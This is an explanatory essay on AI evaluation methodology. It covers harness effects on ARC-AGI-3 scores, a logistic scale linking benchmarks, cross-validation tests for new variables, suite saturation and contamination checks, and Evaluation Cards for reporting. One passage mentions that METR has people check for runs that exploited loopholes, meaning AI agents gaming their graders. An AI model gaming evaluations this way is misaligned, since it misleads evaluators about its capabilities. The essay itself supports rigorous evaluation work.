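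OpenAI had raised the issue in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again on each turn. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI doesn't report a score with only one of the two settings on, so it's unclear which mattered more. The company benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its main point.

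The right harness depends on the claim being made. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and argues that a system with general intelligence should be able to handle those conditions. Scores with the adapter are better evidence of what customers can get from the model, since OpenAI uses the same two features in its products. They are also arguably fairer to compare with human scores, since people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

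Mixing results from the two harnesses produced a misleading comparison. Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but doesn't suggest that the model had almost nothing left to solve. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels the harness.

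### Putting different suites on one scale

If an old suite is too easy for new models and a new one is too hard for old models, few models will have informative scores on both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect such suites through the models that have taken several of them. They assume that model $m$ scores

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

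on benchmark $b$, where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in METR's success curves. $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an old suite has a difficulty of 1.5, an extended one has a difficulty of 2.5, and both have a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2 would score 73% on the old suite and 27% on the extended one. On this scale, the whole drop comes from the harder tasks, because the model's capability is 2 in both cases.

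This works only if enough models have been tested on both suites. If none had, one could add the same amount to the new suite's difficulty and to the capability of every model tested on it without changing any predicted score. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Their data cover 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero to give the scale a fixed reference point.

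A newly extended suite is the hardest kind to place on the scale, because when almost every model fails, the scores barely distinguish a hard suite from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Differences in harness also affect the scale, because much of the data comes from outside sources that didn't run every model the same way. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the gap between Astra's 62.7% and 98.6% equals about 1.9 units of capability, or more than three years of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models.

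#### Why the scale can't recover a missing factor

Imagine that success in real work also depends on a second ability, $F_m$, such as coordinating with colleagues:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(C_m - D) + \gamma F_m\big)$$

If none of the 38 benchmarks requires coordination, a model's coordination ability, $F_m$, doesn't affect any of the scores. Two models could differ greatly in coordination, and their scores would be the same as if they were equally good at it. Adding more benchmarks that don't require coordination wouldn't help. Capability may partly predict coordination, but finding out requires measuring coordination.

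Even when a suite measures a second ability, a single scale can hide it. Ho and colleagues looked at residuals and found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who adds maintainers' merge decisions to the suite should also check the residuals, since GPT-5's poor code quality might otherwise only slightly lower the estimate of its overall capability.

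The scale agrees well with METR's time horizons ($R^2 = 0.85$). This supports the arithmetic, but both measures could omit the same factors because they rely mostly on tasks that a program can grade. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration it found in several measures of AI progress may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

### Deciding whether to keep a variable

A new variable makes a suite more expensive to run and harder to explain, so it needs to earn its place. It should improve predictions on tasks that played no part in choosing it. To test this, an evaluator can leave out one family of similar tasks at a time, fit the remaining results with and without the variable, and compare the errors on the missing family:

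$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(s_i - \hat p_i^{\,\text{without}})^2 - (s_i - \hat p_i^{\,\text{with}})^2\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the actual success rate on task $i$, and the two $\hat p_i$ are the predictions. If $\Delta$ is above zero for most families, the variable helps prediction. Leaving out one task at a time is too lenient, because a closely related task would still be in the data.

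METR tested its own curves this way, using about 80 families. Its standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, but giving all models the same slope predicted unseen families better, so by this criterion the separate slopes weren't justified. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve also predicted better in cross-validation, which supports using it. METR's 2025 result that messiness accounts for a quarter of the unexplained variation doesn't meet this standard, because it describes the same tasks that the analysts fitted.

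Records from work offer another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A breakdown by type of work gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Type of work therefore looks like a useful variable to add to task length. But these are the company's own estimates, and tasks of different types may also differ in length, so an evaluator would have to compare tasks of similar length before keeping the variable.

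A factor should also be able to change a ranking or a decision. Maintainers' reviews meet this criterion, since they moved GPT-5 from second place to a tie for last. If a factor lowers every model's score by about the same proportion, a one-off study can estimate the correction, and the suite doesn't have to measure the factor every time.

The cost of extending a suite includes every future run. According to METR's tracking page, measuring one model takes one to two weeks or more, including checks by several people for runs that exploited loopholes. Suppose a human review costs $40,000 to set up and $5,000 for each of 20 models, or $140,000 in total. If a wrong decision would cost $2 million, the review is worth the money when it has at least a 7% chance of preventing one. If a full review costs more than it is worth, the evaluator can review a random sample of the outputs instead.

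These criteria can be too strict for dangerous capabilities. A task that every model fails can't improve predictions or change a ranking, but a regulator may need to know when a model first succeeds. Such tasks are worth keeping if they take few resources to run.

### Problems with new versions

Factors that a program can't grade need subjective scoring. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design AI evaluations, METR's own researchers scored the designs and found none useful. If the only possible scores are useful and useless, the task can't yet show whether one model is better than another, and a scale with several levels would be more informative. Graders' standards can also change between versions of a suite. If the new version's graders rescore some of the old version's outputs without knowing which outputs are old, a change in strictness won't be mistaken for a change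 in the models.

Hard tasks are expensive to make, and models can soon solve them. Soon after the January release, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. The human times for its longest tasks are also less reliable than before, because METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of 14 in the old suite. With so few hard tasks, a handful can determine the result. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven when METR left out the 34 tasks with public descriptions and solutions, mostly because the model had done so well on the five RE-Bench research problems among them.

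A result like that can also be a sign that a developer trained on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the result to the model's skill at optimisation, which those tasks require. Comparing scores on public and private tasks can't show whether a developer trained on the public ones if the two groups contain different kinds of task. An evaluator could instead write tasks in similar pairs and publish one from each pair, chosen at random. If scores then rose faster on the published tasks than on the private ones, training on the published tasks would be the likely reason.

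Some suites, such as the biothreat prompts, are too hazardous to publish. Readers then can't check the tasks, but an evaluator can still tell them what is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows one way to do this, although the reason for secrecy there was commercial. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redaction and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evaluator of a hazardous suite could also publish the number of tasks in each category, how often graders agreed, and harmless examples, and let vetted outsiders inspect the rest.

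### Recording the release

The harness mix-up over Astra was possible because people often report scores without the conditions that produced them. *Evaluation Cards* provides a format for reporting both. It traces each score through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. For instance, GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a version of MATH, as one index reported it.

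The cards also flag missing settings and incomplete documentation, and show who reported a score and whether two scores are comparable. In an audit of about 100,000 published results, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

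The format has five categories, which follow an evaluation from design to publication. A short card for Time Horizon 1.1 might look like this:

| Category | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Measures success on self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Before execution | 228 tasks, 102 of them unchanged from the old suite; measured human times for five of the 31 longest |
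| Execution | Run with Inspect; several attempts per task; people check suspicious runs |
| Lifecycle | Replaced the 170-task suite in January 2026; curve fitting corrected in March; unreliable above 16 hours |
| Reporting | Old and new horizons published together, with data and code; still missing collaboration, unclear goals and prior knowledge of a project |

A card can be useful even if the evaluator leaves some fields blank. But the platform behind the cards gets most of its information from published documents, so it can't list an omitted factor if the evaluator never mentioned omitting it.
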